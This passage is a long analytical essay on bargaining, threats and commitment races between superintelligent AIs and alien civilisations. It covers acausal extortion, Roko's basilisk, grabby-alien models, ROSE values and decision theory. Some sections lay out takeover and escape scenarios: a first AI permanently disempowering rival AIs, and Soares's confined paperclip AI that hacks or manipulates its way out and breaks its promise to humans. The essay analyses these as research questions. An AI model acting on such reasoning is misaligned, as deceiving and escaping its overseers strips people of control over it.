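Acausal trade has a harmful counterpart, acausal extortion. A could adopt a policy of creating something B hates unless A predicts that B will make paperclips for A. B might then make the paperclips to prevent something it would never see. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the moderators of LessWrong hear from a worried new user about once a month.

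Such a threat needs everything that acausal trade needs. A must predict B's response accurately, and B must understand A well enough for the threat to affect its choice. A would also lose something by carrying out the threat, so it has no reason to make it unless it expects some targets to give in. Critch adds that people who dwell on the worst possible trades are unlikely to find the good ones. That is sensible advice for humans, who can't model a distant superintelligence in any detail, but superintelligences that can would still need a policy for dealing with threats.

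ECL is less open to this kind of abuse. An agent that threatens others has evidence that agents who reason like it are making threats too, some of them against its own values. If the correlation between their decisions is strong enough to justify helping, it also gives the agent a reason not to threaten. But this restrains only agents that take ECL seriously and believe that their potential victims, or others able to harm what they value, reason as they do. A CDT agent whose threats others could predict, and which could commit to carrying them out, would have no such reason to hold back.

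## The view that strength and distance leave little to bargain over

Deals and threats both require that each side can give, withhold or destroy something the other wants. In the 100-unit dispute, A had only a modest advantage, so each side could gain 10 by avoiding war. Suppose instead that A is certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 unit. War is then worth 99 to A and nothing to B. If they avoid war and split the saved unit evenly, each gains only half a unit, and A could easily lose more than that by negotiating and checking that B keeps its word.

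Many encounters might be this lopsided, and others might never happen because the parties are too far apart.

### A decisive lead on one planet

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one AI on Earth would end up without rivals. They assume that the first sufficiently capable AI will try to disempower any later one permanently, and that the later one will prepare a defence. The first AI succeeds if

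attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The time an AI needs to become capable of attack or defence cancels out, because they assume it is the same for both.

Suppose a defence takes about 3 days to prepare. If the lag averages 60 days and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, the first AI almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, its chance of winning is only about 0.3%.

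Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. But a defender with far more resources might find nearly all the flaws, and the lag between projects shrinks as more of them compete. So a decisive lead is possible, but it isn't the obvious outcome.

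If the first AI does have such a lead, it has a reason to use it early. A rival that can't defend itself has little to offer, and leaving it alone gives it time to catch up.

### Why a good decision theory would not make the stronger side share

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, argues that people misunderstand the theory when they hope an AI following FDT or UDT would leave humans a share of its resources because such agents tend to cooperate. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's action depends on the agent's choice. If someone had filled the boxes without predicting anything, the agent would take both. It would also normally defect against an opponent that cooperates no matter what the agent does.

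Suppose humans have confined an AI that wants only paperclips, and it promises them half the universe in return for its release. Soares expects that such an AI would simply hack or manipulate its way out, but he considers what would follow if it couldn't. Let *k* be the probability that the humans release the AI if it would keep its promise, and *b* the probability that they release it if it would break it. Keeping the promise gets it half the universe and breaking it gets it everything, so it should keep the promise only if

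*k* × ½ > *b*

An AI that promises humans half the universe in return for its release gains by keeping its word only if the humans are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would keep the promise as one that would break it. But humans who don't understand how the AI will decide in the distant future can't tell the two kinds apart. They might release it because they think a 50% chance of half the universe is better than anything the next AI would give them. In that case they would have released a promise-breaker too, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its word.

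Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet. For a share *x*, the AI should keep its promise if *k* × (1 − *x*) is more than *b*. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources, so even a tiny ability to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones seems to be enough. Soares replies that the AI could later study what the humans had checked and become almost certain that their decision didn't depend on whether it would keep its promise. Reaching the required confidence is like correctly predicting 80 coin tosses in a row, which he thinks a superintelligence could do. This reply is weaker than his argument about half the universe, because it requires near-perfect knowledge of a past decision.

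Soares adds that humans who could verify such a promise would understand minds well enough to build an AI that shared their values, and wouldn't need the deal. This is a strong objection to relying on bargains with a misaligned AI. It applies less well between two superintelligences, because the weaker one might be able to read the stronger one's code, though it would still need something to offer. The stronger one might also hide part of its design from less capable partners and cooperate only with those able to find it.

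### When expanding civilisations would meet

Rival projects on Earth may be only months apart, but civilisations around different stars could arise millions or billions of years apart, so the first to expand might find nobody able to resist it. How often mature civilisations would meet depends on how common they are and how fast they spread.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate this with a model of "grabby" civilisations. These expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until others displace them. The model has three parameters:

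- **How steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time.** Life may have to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.
- **How often grabby civilisations start.** Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as a random draw from their starting dates. They argue that this is reasonable even if humans never expand.
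- **How fast they expand.** Slow civilisations would be visible as huge patches in the sky, but we see none. Civilisations expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would ever see one coming. This leads Hanson and colleagues to estimate speeds above half that of light.

They estimate *n* from Earth's history. If *e* hard steps occurred here during a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, each step should take 5.4 ÷ (*e* + 1) billion years on average, and the time left after the last step should average the same. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests that *e* is 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. They use 6 as a middle value for *n* and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

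The model would also explain why humans appeared so early. Some stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should arise long after ours. But if grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have appeared before they arrived.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40-50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the waiting times for two of their scenarios.

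| Expansion speed and *n* | 25% chance of a meeting within | 75% chance of a meeting within |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 188 million years | 882 million years |

### How firm are these estimates?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the probability of grabby civilisations existing within the region we could ever reach depends heavily on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers. This favours theories with many observers like us and makes it almost certain that there are grabby civilisations within reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn from the observers who actually exist in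 some chosen class, which favours theories on which we are typical.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the second assumption, but it gets a different result: a 64% to 92% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, depending on how common it initially assumes life to be. Aliens don't need to set a deadline for humanity to be typical, because humanity would also be typical if planets around long-lived stars were uninhabitable. If we assume those planets are certainly habitable, the result reverses and aliens probably exist within reach.

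In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) models self-spreading technology using only a constant rate of new outbreaks, a speed and a starting date. He does not use the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. He finds that even rare outbreaks could have filled half the universe by now. If the technology spread at a tenth of the speed of light, this would take more than about one outbreak per million galaxies. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

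*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilisations would be visible. If they aren't, we can infer little about their speed from the empty sky. This matters less for estimating when they would meet, because the grabby model's timescale depends mainly on when humanity appeared, and slower civilisations would start closer together. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the model is hard to reconcile with the principle that no region of the universe is special on the largest scales. This seems a mild problem, since the model gives every region the same chance of producing a civilisation and only implies that observers like us live in regions nobody has reached yet.

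### How equal would they be at a frontier?

Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether two civilisations fight or keep a peaceful border after they meet. In their simulations, the earliest civilisations tend to become the largest, while later ones fill the gaps between them.

A larger civilisation might still have little advantage at the border. Suppose civilisations A and B start 1 billion light years apart, which is roughly how far from us *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) places such civilisations. A starts 500 million years earlier, and both expand at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they meet 1.25 billion years after A started. A's territory then has a radius of 625 million light years and B's 375 million, so A controls about 4.6 times as much space.

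The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a simple model of conflict in which a civilisation's chance of winning everything is proportional to its volume. This would give A an 82% chance against B. But in the first million years of a war, each side can draw only on resources within 500,000 light years of the border, and both have about the same amount there. Most of A's extra resources are hundreds of millions of years away.

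Technology could be nearly equal too, since even B has had 750 million years to develop. If the laws of physics limit what technology can do, and both sides reached that limit long ago, A's head start no longer matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk also expects civilisations to be technologically mature by the time they meet. If there is no such limit, or if one side misses an important discovery, A's extra 500 million years could be decisive.

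The most lopsided encounters would be with civilisations that hadn't begun to expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, in their middle scenario, we should expect another of these to have ever existed in our galaxy only if they outnumber grabby civilisations by more than 10,000 to one. But a civilisation that spreads over millions of galaxies might still come across some. A young civilisation in its path would be in much the same position as humans facing Soares's paperclip maximiser.

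### The Dark Forest argument

Meeting a stronger civilisation could be so dangerous that it would be better never to be noticed. This idea takes its name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares the universe to a forest full of silent hunters. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every civilisation's first concern is to survive.
2. Civilisations tend to grow, but the universe's resources are limited.
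3. Distant civilisations can't verify each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, neither can be sure that the other knows this.
4. Technology can advance so quickly that a weak civilisation becomes dangerous before a reply to a message arrives.
5. The safest policy is therefore to hide and to destroy any civilisation that reveals itself.

Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as one possible explanation for why we see no aliens and argues that it would make alien AIs a threat to humanity. He also warns that such speculation could be a distraction.

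The argument resembles Fearon's case of two gunslingers, but a first shot could also fail. Let *V* be the value a civilisation places on its survival and *c* the cost of a strike. Let *q* be the chance that its neighbour will destroy it if left alone, and *r* the chance that some of the neighbour's forces survive a strike and destroy it in return. Ignoring any benefits from trade, striking first is better only if

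*q* > *r* + *c* ÷ *V*

If a strike uses few resources compared with what survival is worth, the choice depends on whether leaving the neighbour alone is more dangerous than attacking it. The Dark Forest argument assumes that the hazard of leaving it alone, *q*, is substantial and that the hazard of attacking, *r*, is close to zero. This could be true of a neighbour confined to a single planet, but hardly of one with thousands of hidden bases. A strike might also reveal the attacker's position to others, which would raise *r* even if the target were defenceless.

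Hiding is also difficult. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for over two billion years, and a distant civilisation with good telescopes could have detected it. A hunter that destroyed every planet with signs of life would have had plenty of time to destroy ours. Either no such hunter is near enough, or hunters wait for signs of technology, which leaves them much less time to act.

Not every civilisation would choose to hide, either. Kipping cites Wright and colleagues, who warn against explanations that require every civilisation to behave alike. A single expanding civilisation can take the galaxies that the hidden ones leave empty, and it becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

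### Attacking across light years

A planet is an easy target because it can't change course. A projectile of 30,000 tonnes moving at half the speed of light would carry about 4 × 10²³ joules, comparable to common estimates for the impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a thousandth of a second, so a civilisation that could harness even a small part of a star's output would have enough energy to launch such a weapon.

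Time is a greater obstacle. Suppose an attacker 1,000 light years away detects a civilisation's first radio signals and immediately launches a projectile at half the speed of light. The signals took 1,000 years to arrive and the projectile needs another 2,000, so the target has 3,000 years from its first signals to prepare or leave. If the target started expanding at half the speed of light when it sent those signals, the projectile would reach its outermost settlements a quarter of the way through the journey.

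A target 1,000 light years away that sees a projectile launched at half the speed of light has 1,000 years of warning before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning falls to about 10 years. The target could put gravel in the projectile's path, and at half the speed of light each gram would hit with the energy of about 3,000 tonnes of TNT. The attacker could respond by sending many projectiles or ones that steer. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage between mature civilisations.

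Self-replicating weapons might not stop a target that spreads. According to Kipping, Sagan and Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down self-replicating probes. Forgan found in 2019 that such hunters would generally do little to reduce the number of probes.

Even a successful attack might gain the attacker little. Sterilising a planet wins no territory, since the attacker still has to send settlers if it wants the star. The main benefits are removing a possible danger and preventing the target from claiming other stars. Both are greatest before the target expands, when the attacker may not yet know that the target exists. An attack on a mature civilisation destroys only a tiny part of its resources and gives the survivors a reason to retaliate.

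The Dark Forest argument is therefore most plausible within a single galaxy containing several young civilisations. There, a flight of a few thousand years is short compared with the millions of years by which one civilisation may precede another. At a distance of a billion light years, an attacker would see its target as it was a billion years ago, and its weapon would take at least another billion years to arrive. Two civilisations that started at about the same time and expanded at half the speed of light would meet long before the weapon arrived.

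### When the weaker side still has something to bargain with

A weak civilisation may be able to destroy what it can't defend. It might erase valuable knowledge, wreck its computers or waste the fuel in its stars. Suppose A is again certain to defeat B at a cost of 1 unit, but B can destroy 30 of the 100 units before it loses. War is now worth 69 to A and nothing to B. Avoiding war saves 31 units, and splitting that saving evenly gives A 84.5 and B 15.5.

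In an extreme case, B could destroy everything. Hanson and colleagues mention false vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so B's target would get no warning. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could trigger it, but if one could, the smallest civilisation would have as much destructive power as the largest.

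But such power helps B only if A believes that B might use it. Once B has lost, it gains nothing by destroying what remains, so B would need a device that carries out the threat automatically if it is a CDT agent. The danger also gives A a stronger reason to disarm B by surprise, or to attack before B can build the device.

Prediction can give the weaker side a different kind of influence. Suppose two rival AIs on Earth each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and each values resources at the square root of their amount. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of getting 100 units or nothing, worth 5 on average. If the winner leaves the loser 20 units, each has an even chance of getting 80 or 20, worth about 6.7. Both would therefore like to agree to this split before they know who will win. After winning, a UDT agent would hand over the 20 units if the other side's willingness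 to do the same had depended on its own, while a CDT agent that hadn't bound itself beforehand would keep everything.

Soares argues for a demanding condition: each AI must be able to tell whether the other would really keep its side of the deal. A promise based on a vague similarity between them isn't enough. The same condition applies to acausal trade between distant agents, where military strength is irrelevant.

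Distant civilisations that care about the losers of a conflict on Earth are also unlikely to secure much for them through trade. Soares points out that a benevolent civilisation could do more good where resources are easier to get than by trading with a paperclip maximiser for some of its own. He thinks it somewhat more plausible that the maximiser would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it met at a frontier. The humans' survival would then depend on the aliens' compassion, whatever decision theory the AI used.

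The other views about encounters therefore apply under different conditions:

| Condition | Deals instead of war | Commitment races | Cooperation without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI on Earth has a decisive lead | Little to trade, unless the weaker side can destroy something valuable | Little reason for the leader to bind itself | Possible with distant agents, or through an agreement made before the lead was clear |
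| Rivals on Earth are nearly equal | Strong case, if they can verify promises | Serious risk if they can bind themselves before talking | Possible, but direct deals are easier |
| Mature equals meet at a frontier | Good case for matters both can check at the border | Serious risk, since both may have bound themselves long before | Possible before and after they meet |
| A mature civilisation reaches a young one | Little to trade | Little effect unless the young one has a credible means of destruction | Depends on the stronger side's reasoning |
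| Agents never exchange a signal | No war to avoid | Possible through prediction | The only form of cooperation available |

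## Whether refusing threats makes them unprofitable

When neither side can take what it wants by force, either may try threats. A common view is that a well-designed agent never gives in to threats, so nobody gains by threatening it. Sceptics reply that refusing is also a commitment. Agents might race to commit to refusing demands instead of racing to make them, and their commitments could still clash.

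### Which threats refusal prevents

Suppose that A and B each peacefully hold 50 units, and that war would leave A with 48 and B with 32. A considers demanding 65 and threatening war. If B gives in, A gains 15. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A loses 2. Let *r* be the chance that B refuses. The threat is worth making only if

15 × (1 − *r*) > 2 × *r*

which means that *r* must be below 15/17, or about 88%. If A can predict that B always refuses, it has no reason to threaten. But it would still threaten a B that refused four times out of five, because this war costs A so little.

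Refusal deters A only if A predicts it before committing. If A has already committed to fighting unless it gets 65, a CDT or EDT agent that is still free to choose would take the remaining 35 rather than fight. A UDT agent might refuse if it expects a policy of refusing to prevent enough other threats to justify an occasional war.

Parfit, who described the person certain to carry out any threat she makes, also considered the defence of ignoring threats. In his example, two people share an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the bomber forgets the change and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The victim refuses and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore the threat over the coconut. Defenders of UDT would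 say both were rational.

Parfit notes that the escape also depended on an oversight by the bomber, who could have threatened in advance to disregard any such change in the victim. If the bomber had already committed himself to that, becoming a person who ignores threats would have been fatal for the victim, so it still matters who commits first.

Two agents that refuse threats can also end up in conflict if they use different baselines to decide what counts as a threat. In the game of Chicken with the two fleets, each fleet may think that it is simply flying to the star, regard the other's refusal to yield as a threat, and keep going.

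### Yudkowsky's graded rule

Yudkowsky's procedure of falling back on deals that are worse for both sides comes from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which uses the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times by agents that can read each other's code. Each agent gets 12 in total if both always cooperate, and 8 if both always defect. If the other agent offers a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to itself, Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise every agent that can read your code will offer you only that deal.

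But the other side may sincerely believe that a fair result would be 11 for you and 13 for itself. Yudkowsky would refuse this too, but he would accept a deal worth 10 to you and 11 to the other side, which is better for both of you than defecting. The other side gets less than the 12 it would get under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. In general, he would accept an unfair deal only if both sides do worse than they would under the deal he considers fair.

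He later described a version that uses chance, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post about commitment races. Suppose A claims part of 100 units, and both get nothing if B rejects the claim. A claims 60, but B thinks 50 each is fair, so B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it would have done better to claim 50. For any claim *x* above 50, B accepts with a probability just under 50 ÷ *x*.

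| A's claim | B accepts with a probability just under | A's average | B's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

If A demands 60 because it sincerely believes it deserves that much, the two lose about a sixth of the value on average, whereas they would lose all of it if B refused outright.

The rule needs adjusting when conflict still leaves A with something. If A would get *d* from conflict and B thinks *f* is A's fair share, B should accept a claim of *x* with a probability just under

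(*f* − *d*) ÷ (*x* − *d*)

In the original 100-unit dispute, A would get 48 from war, B thought A's fair share was 58, and A insisted on 60. The formula again gives 5/6 (10 ÷ 12), so A and B would fight about one time in six, and their average loss would fall from 20 units to a little over 3.

A one-in-six chance of war over 2 units is still alarming. The 2013 version of the rule avoids this risk by letting the two sides agree on a deal that both consider slightly unfair. For example, A could take 57 units and B 39, with 4 left unused.

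In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets the share that the other thinks is fair for it. If A thinks 60-40 is fair and B thinks 50-50 is, A gets 50 and B gets 40, so they lose only 10. But A would get 50 from B however much it claimed, so it could claim 70 without losing anything, in case it ever met an agent that would give in. Yudkowsky objected that a few agents that give in would therefore lead everyone to raise their claims. Two agents that each claimed 70 would get only 30 apiece.

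Agents who give in also weaken the graded rule. Suppose A can't tell its counterparts apart, and 20% of them always accept a claim of 60. To make the claim unprofitable, the others must accept it less than 79% of the time. If 80% always accept, the others must accept less than one time in six. If more than five sixths always accept, the claim is profitable even if everyone else always refuses. B's refusal therefore protects B only if A can recognise that B refuses, or if enough other agents refuse too.

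B must also be able to see what A has claimed. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies bargaining in which the responder observes claims imperfectly. Conflict then sometimes occurs even when both sides know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder knows. Civilisations at a frontier could easily have this problem, because each would judge the other from old and incomplete information.

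A penalty may also fail if the claimant has other options. Yudkowsky describes a buyer who insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips. If a seller responds by selling only half as many, the buyer can get the other half from the next seller on the same terms and lose nothing.

Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has an idea of a fair deal. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises his rule to more players by giving each a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. An AI would still need a way to decide which outcomes belong in that set.

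### A fair share that ignores threats

The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define a fair deal without giving weight to threats. An earlier post in the same series, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, discusses solutions based on an imagined contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. These solutions reward an agent for being able to hurt the other side.

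For example, suppose B controls a star near A's border. A can only offer payments, and B has three options.

| B's option | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mine the star | 10 | 40 |
| Build a power station that both can use | 50 | 30 |
| Destroy the star | −100 | 35 |

The power station gives the highest total, 80. If B could only mine or build, the imagined contest would lead it to mine, for a total of 50. Splitting the gain of 30 evenly would then give A 25 and B 55. If B can also destroy the star, which it would never do for its own sake, the contest leads it to do that instead. Splitting the gain from avoiding this gives A −27.5 and B 107.5, so B gains 52.5 from having the option.

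ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two sides that can pay each other, it works like this:

1. One side gets the initiative. It chooses its own action and assumes that the other will respond with whatever is best for itself.
2. It offers the other side just enough to choose the response with the highest total value instead, and keeps the rest. Let *S* be the most that it can get in this way.
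3. If an even better joint plan exists, the other side proposes it, guarantees the first side *S* and keeps the remainder.
4. Each side's ROSE value is the average of what it would get with and without the initiative.

If *T* is the highest total the two can achieve, A's ROSE value is

½ × *T* + ½ × (*S* for A − *S* for B)

In the example, *T* is 80. If A has the initiative, it expects B to mine the star and get 40, so A pays B 10 to build the power station instead, which leaves A with 40. If B has the initiative, it can secure 40 by mining the star. Each side's ROSE value is therefore 40. B's ability to destroy the star makes no difference, since mining is better for B.

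Weapons that only destroy part of the other side's payoff don't change how much A can extract either. If A could destroy 20 units of B's payoff whatever B did, the highest total would fall from 80 to 60, and the most B could get for itself would fall from 40 to 20. A can extract the difference between these two amounts, which would still be 40.

A can still profit from a threat that depends on what B does. Suppose A sets a trap that makes mining or destroying the star worthless to B but does not affect the power station. If B considers only its own payoff, its best response is now to build the station and get 30, so A can extract 50. The ROSE values become 45 for A and 35 for B. A harsher trap would gain A nothing more, since B would build the station anyway. The inventor of the ROSE value acknowledged this weakness and later reported a two-player rule that provably avoids it, but said much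 work remained.

Under the ROSE value, some apparently reasonable demands also count as threats. One commenter imagined a baker who will throw away a loaf he has already baked unless a customer buys it. The customer would owe him about a cent, or his costs plus a cent if they had bargained before he baked it. A baker who refuses to bake without a decent profit is turning down a deal that would benefit him slightly, so his refusal counts as a threat and doesn't raise the price.

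Calculating a ROSE value requires knowing both sides' options and how much each side values each outcome. The basic version assumes that the sides can pay each other in a common currency. Without one, a dispute may have several ROSE values, and the sides must agree on which to use. The inventor suggested bargaining again over that choice, with less at stake in each round. But a stubborn agent could still threaten to ruin everything over the last small difference.

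The most important assumption is that the side without the initiative does what is best for itself. B may instead have committed itself to destroying the star unless A pays. A can calculate that it deserves 40, but this won't stop B. An AI can use the ROSE value to decide what is fair and the graded rule to decide how to respond when others disagree, but neither guarantees that the other side has considered how the AI will respond.

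### Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Wei Dai

Yudkowsky argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. He had developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other to be rational would have to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended similar doubt about the claim that whoever commits first in a dispute over $10 gets $9. He found it especially suspicious that, by this argument, the agent with less computing power could have the advantage.

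The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is limited because, as another commenter pointed out, agents in less symmetrical games must also choose among several outcomes that can seem fair, perhaps before they know anything about each other's programs.

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. His argument concerned agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and an agent that sometimes turns down 40 units and gets nothing isn't one of them. But he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would reason as Yudkowsky does. Experts asked for a theory of rationality today would probably suggest CDT, EDT or standard game theory, and developers might build one of these into an AI. An AI might also learn to reason this way early on, since it works well when there is nobody to bargain with. By the time the AI could change how it makes decisions,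 it might already be in a commitment race.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) likewise warns that early AGIs might be much better at other things than at bargaining.

Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Dai thought the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some cooperation along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

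Another commenter asked what would happen if the other side used a similar strategy at a higher level. A could commit to punishing B for thinking that 50-50 is fair, and punish it more the further its idea of fairness is from A's. If B adapted to avoid punishment, it would adopt A's idea. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would bargain in a way that never rewards an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would, since one that expected others to adapt to it would have a reason to be stubborn.

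Kokotajlo became fairly optimistic in later comments, although he still considered the problem one of his top priorities. An agent has less reason to bully others if it expects many of them to have defences. One defence he suggested is a component that recognises attempts at exploitation and stops the AI from giving in to them, even when giving in would have the best expected consequences. But an opponent that could simulate the AI in detail might find a kind of exploitation that the component doesn't recognise.

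Kokotajlo noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured, because humans often give in to threats and AIs that learn from them might do the same. A human exploiter also has to keep its victims alive and fairly content if it wants their labour, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. The kidnapping comparison is more encouraging for rivals on Earth than for distant agents, who have no government to protect them.

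### The April 2025 proposal

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each side commit before modelling the other, so that it learns of any threat only after committing, when the threat can no longer influence it. It argued that this leaves plenty of time to think, because an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, or before its own deliberations become too complex for others to simulate.

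Both sides might then commit to claims that add up to more than 100%. To prevent a disaster, each would punish the overlap by degrees. Suppose A and B each claim 51% of a pie:

1. They start with 50% each. Each is willing to let the other have only 49%, so it destroys 1% of the pie from the other's share.
2. Each also destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which it falls short of its own claim. Both have 49%, which is 2 points short, so each loses another point and ends up with 48%.
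3. Now both are 3 points short, so the penalty increases and they fall to 47.5%, then 47.25%, and so on.
4. They can skip these steps and go straight to the final result, 47% each.

The additional penalty in step 2 is meant to discourage greedy claims. If B only stopped A from getting more than 49%, A could claim 70% without losing anything more, on the chance that B had asked for only 30%. Armstrong's rule has the same problem.

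Under this scheme, the pie shrinks by three times the overlap. If both sides claim 51%, they lose 6% of the pie. If both claim 60%, they lose 60% of it and each side gets 20%. If both claim two thirds or more, nothing is left. The table compares the rules for a case in which A sincerely claims 60 and B sincerely claims 50.

| How they deal with the overlap | A gets | B gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
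| Outright refusal | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Graded acceptance, on average | about 50 | about 33 | about 17 |
| Armstrong's rule | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| April 2025 penalties | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The author soon became less confident. On 13 April he gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to influence it before it committed. Three days later he described a possibly fatal flaw.

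The flaw concerns agents that have bound themselves so rigidly that they can't bargain. Suppose such an agent demands 70. B could add an exception to its own commitment and accept 30, but only when the other agent bound itself without knowing that B would make this exception. B would then get 30 instead of a conflict. The exception wouldn't encourage agents to bind themselves, because it excludes any agent it might have influenced. But if B and others reason this way, an agent that binds itself without knowing about the exception gets 70, so agents again have a reason to race to commit.

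One commenter replied that B should refuse to punish the earlier decision to become a rock. If many greedy agents turned themselves into rocks and hid the rocks' origin, others would grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse them too. The author thought this might be a better argument than his own. The argument requires B's refusal to influence, by prediction or similar reasoning, an agent that may be much simpler than B and unable to simulate it. He eventually considered this possible, because a complex mind might decide using simpler procedures that the other agent can imagine. He still thought the penalties could stop a small overlap from escalating, but no longer claimed that avoiding influence is easy.

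### What would settle the disagreement

Whether B should refuse depends on how many of the agents it might face would adjust their claims to its policy. Suppose B thinks 50 is fair. A share *s* of these agents predict B's policy and claim 60 only if that gets them more than claiming 50. The rest have already committed to claiming 60. If B always gives in, it gets 40 with every agent. If it always refuses, it gets 50 with the first group and only the value of conflict with the second. Under the graded rule, it gets 50 with the first group and sometimes ends up in conflict with the second.

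| Value of conflict to each side | Outright refusal beats giving in if *s* is above | The graded rule beats giving in if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| −100 | 93% | 47% |

The graded rule can therefore be worth following even if slightly more than half of the other agents have already bound themselves. This is a good reason to prefer it to both refusing outright and giving in, at least when the excessive claims are moderate. But it doesn't show that *s* will be high, which depends partly on what the agents believe about one another.

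Yudkowsky's side would have strong support if a general decision theory led to something like the graded rule, even among agents that start with different beliefs, and explained why capable agents would discover the rule before binding themselves to something else. The sceptics' case would be stronger if someone proved that, under every such policy, some agents with realistic beliefs would still have good reason to bind themselves in ignorance.

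Researchers could also run experiments that let some learning agents commit before they learn about their counterparts, and have others follow the graded rule. If early commitment died out from almost any starting mix of the two, refusal would probably make threats unprofitable in the long run. If the result depended on the mix, the bargaining habits of the first AIs could determine whether their successors threaten each other, provided those habits lasted.

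## Whether an early AI's decision theory would last until the encounter

By the time of an encounter, a superintelligence may have replaced every part of the AI it grew from. Decision theory seems an obvious part to repair, since a CDT agent can see that it does badly against good predictors and can rewrite its own code. Designers could start with almost any decision theory if the AI would later fix the problem completely, but if it would fix only part of it, their choice could still affect deals made millions of years later.

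### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and is about to be copied. It will then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate and raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, even though the agent will no longer follow CDT afterward.

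Now suppose the agents' first chance to rewrite themselves comes after the copying. Each reasons that its rewrite would have no effect on the other, and that it does better by defecting whatever the other does. Neither rewrites itself, and each gets 1. Only the timing has changed from the previous case, and the agents have the same goals and intelligence.

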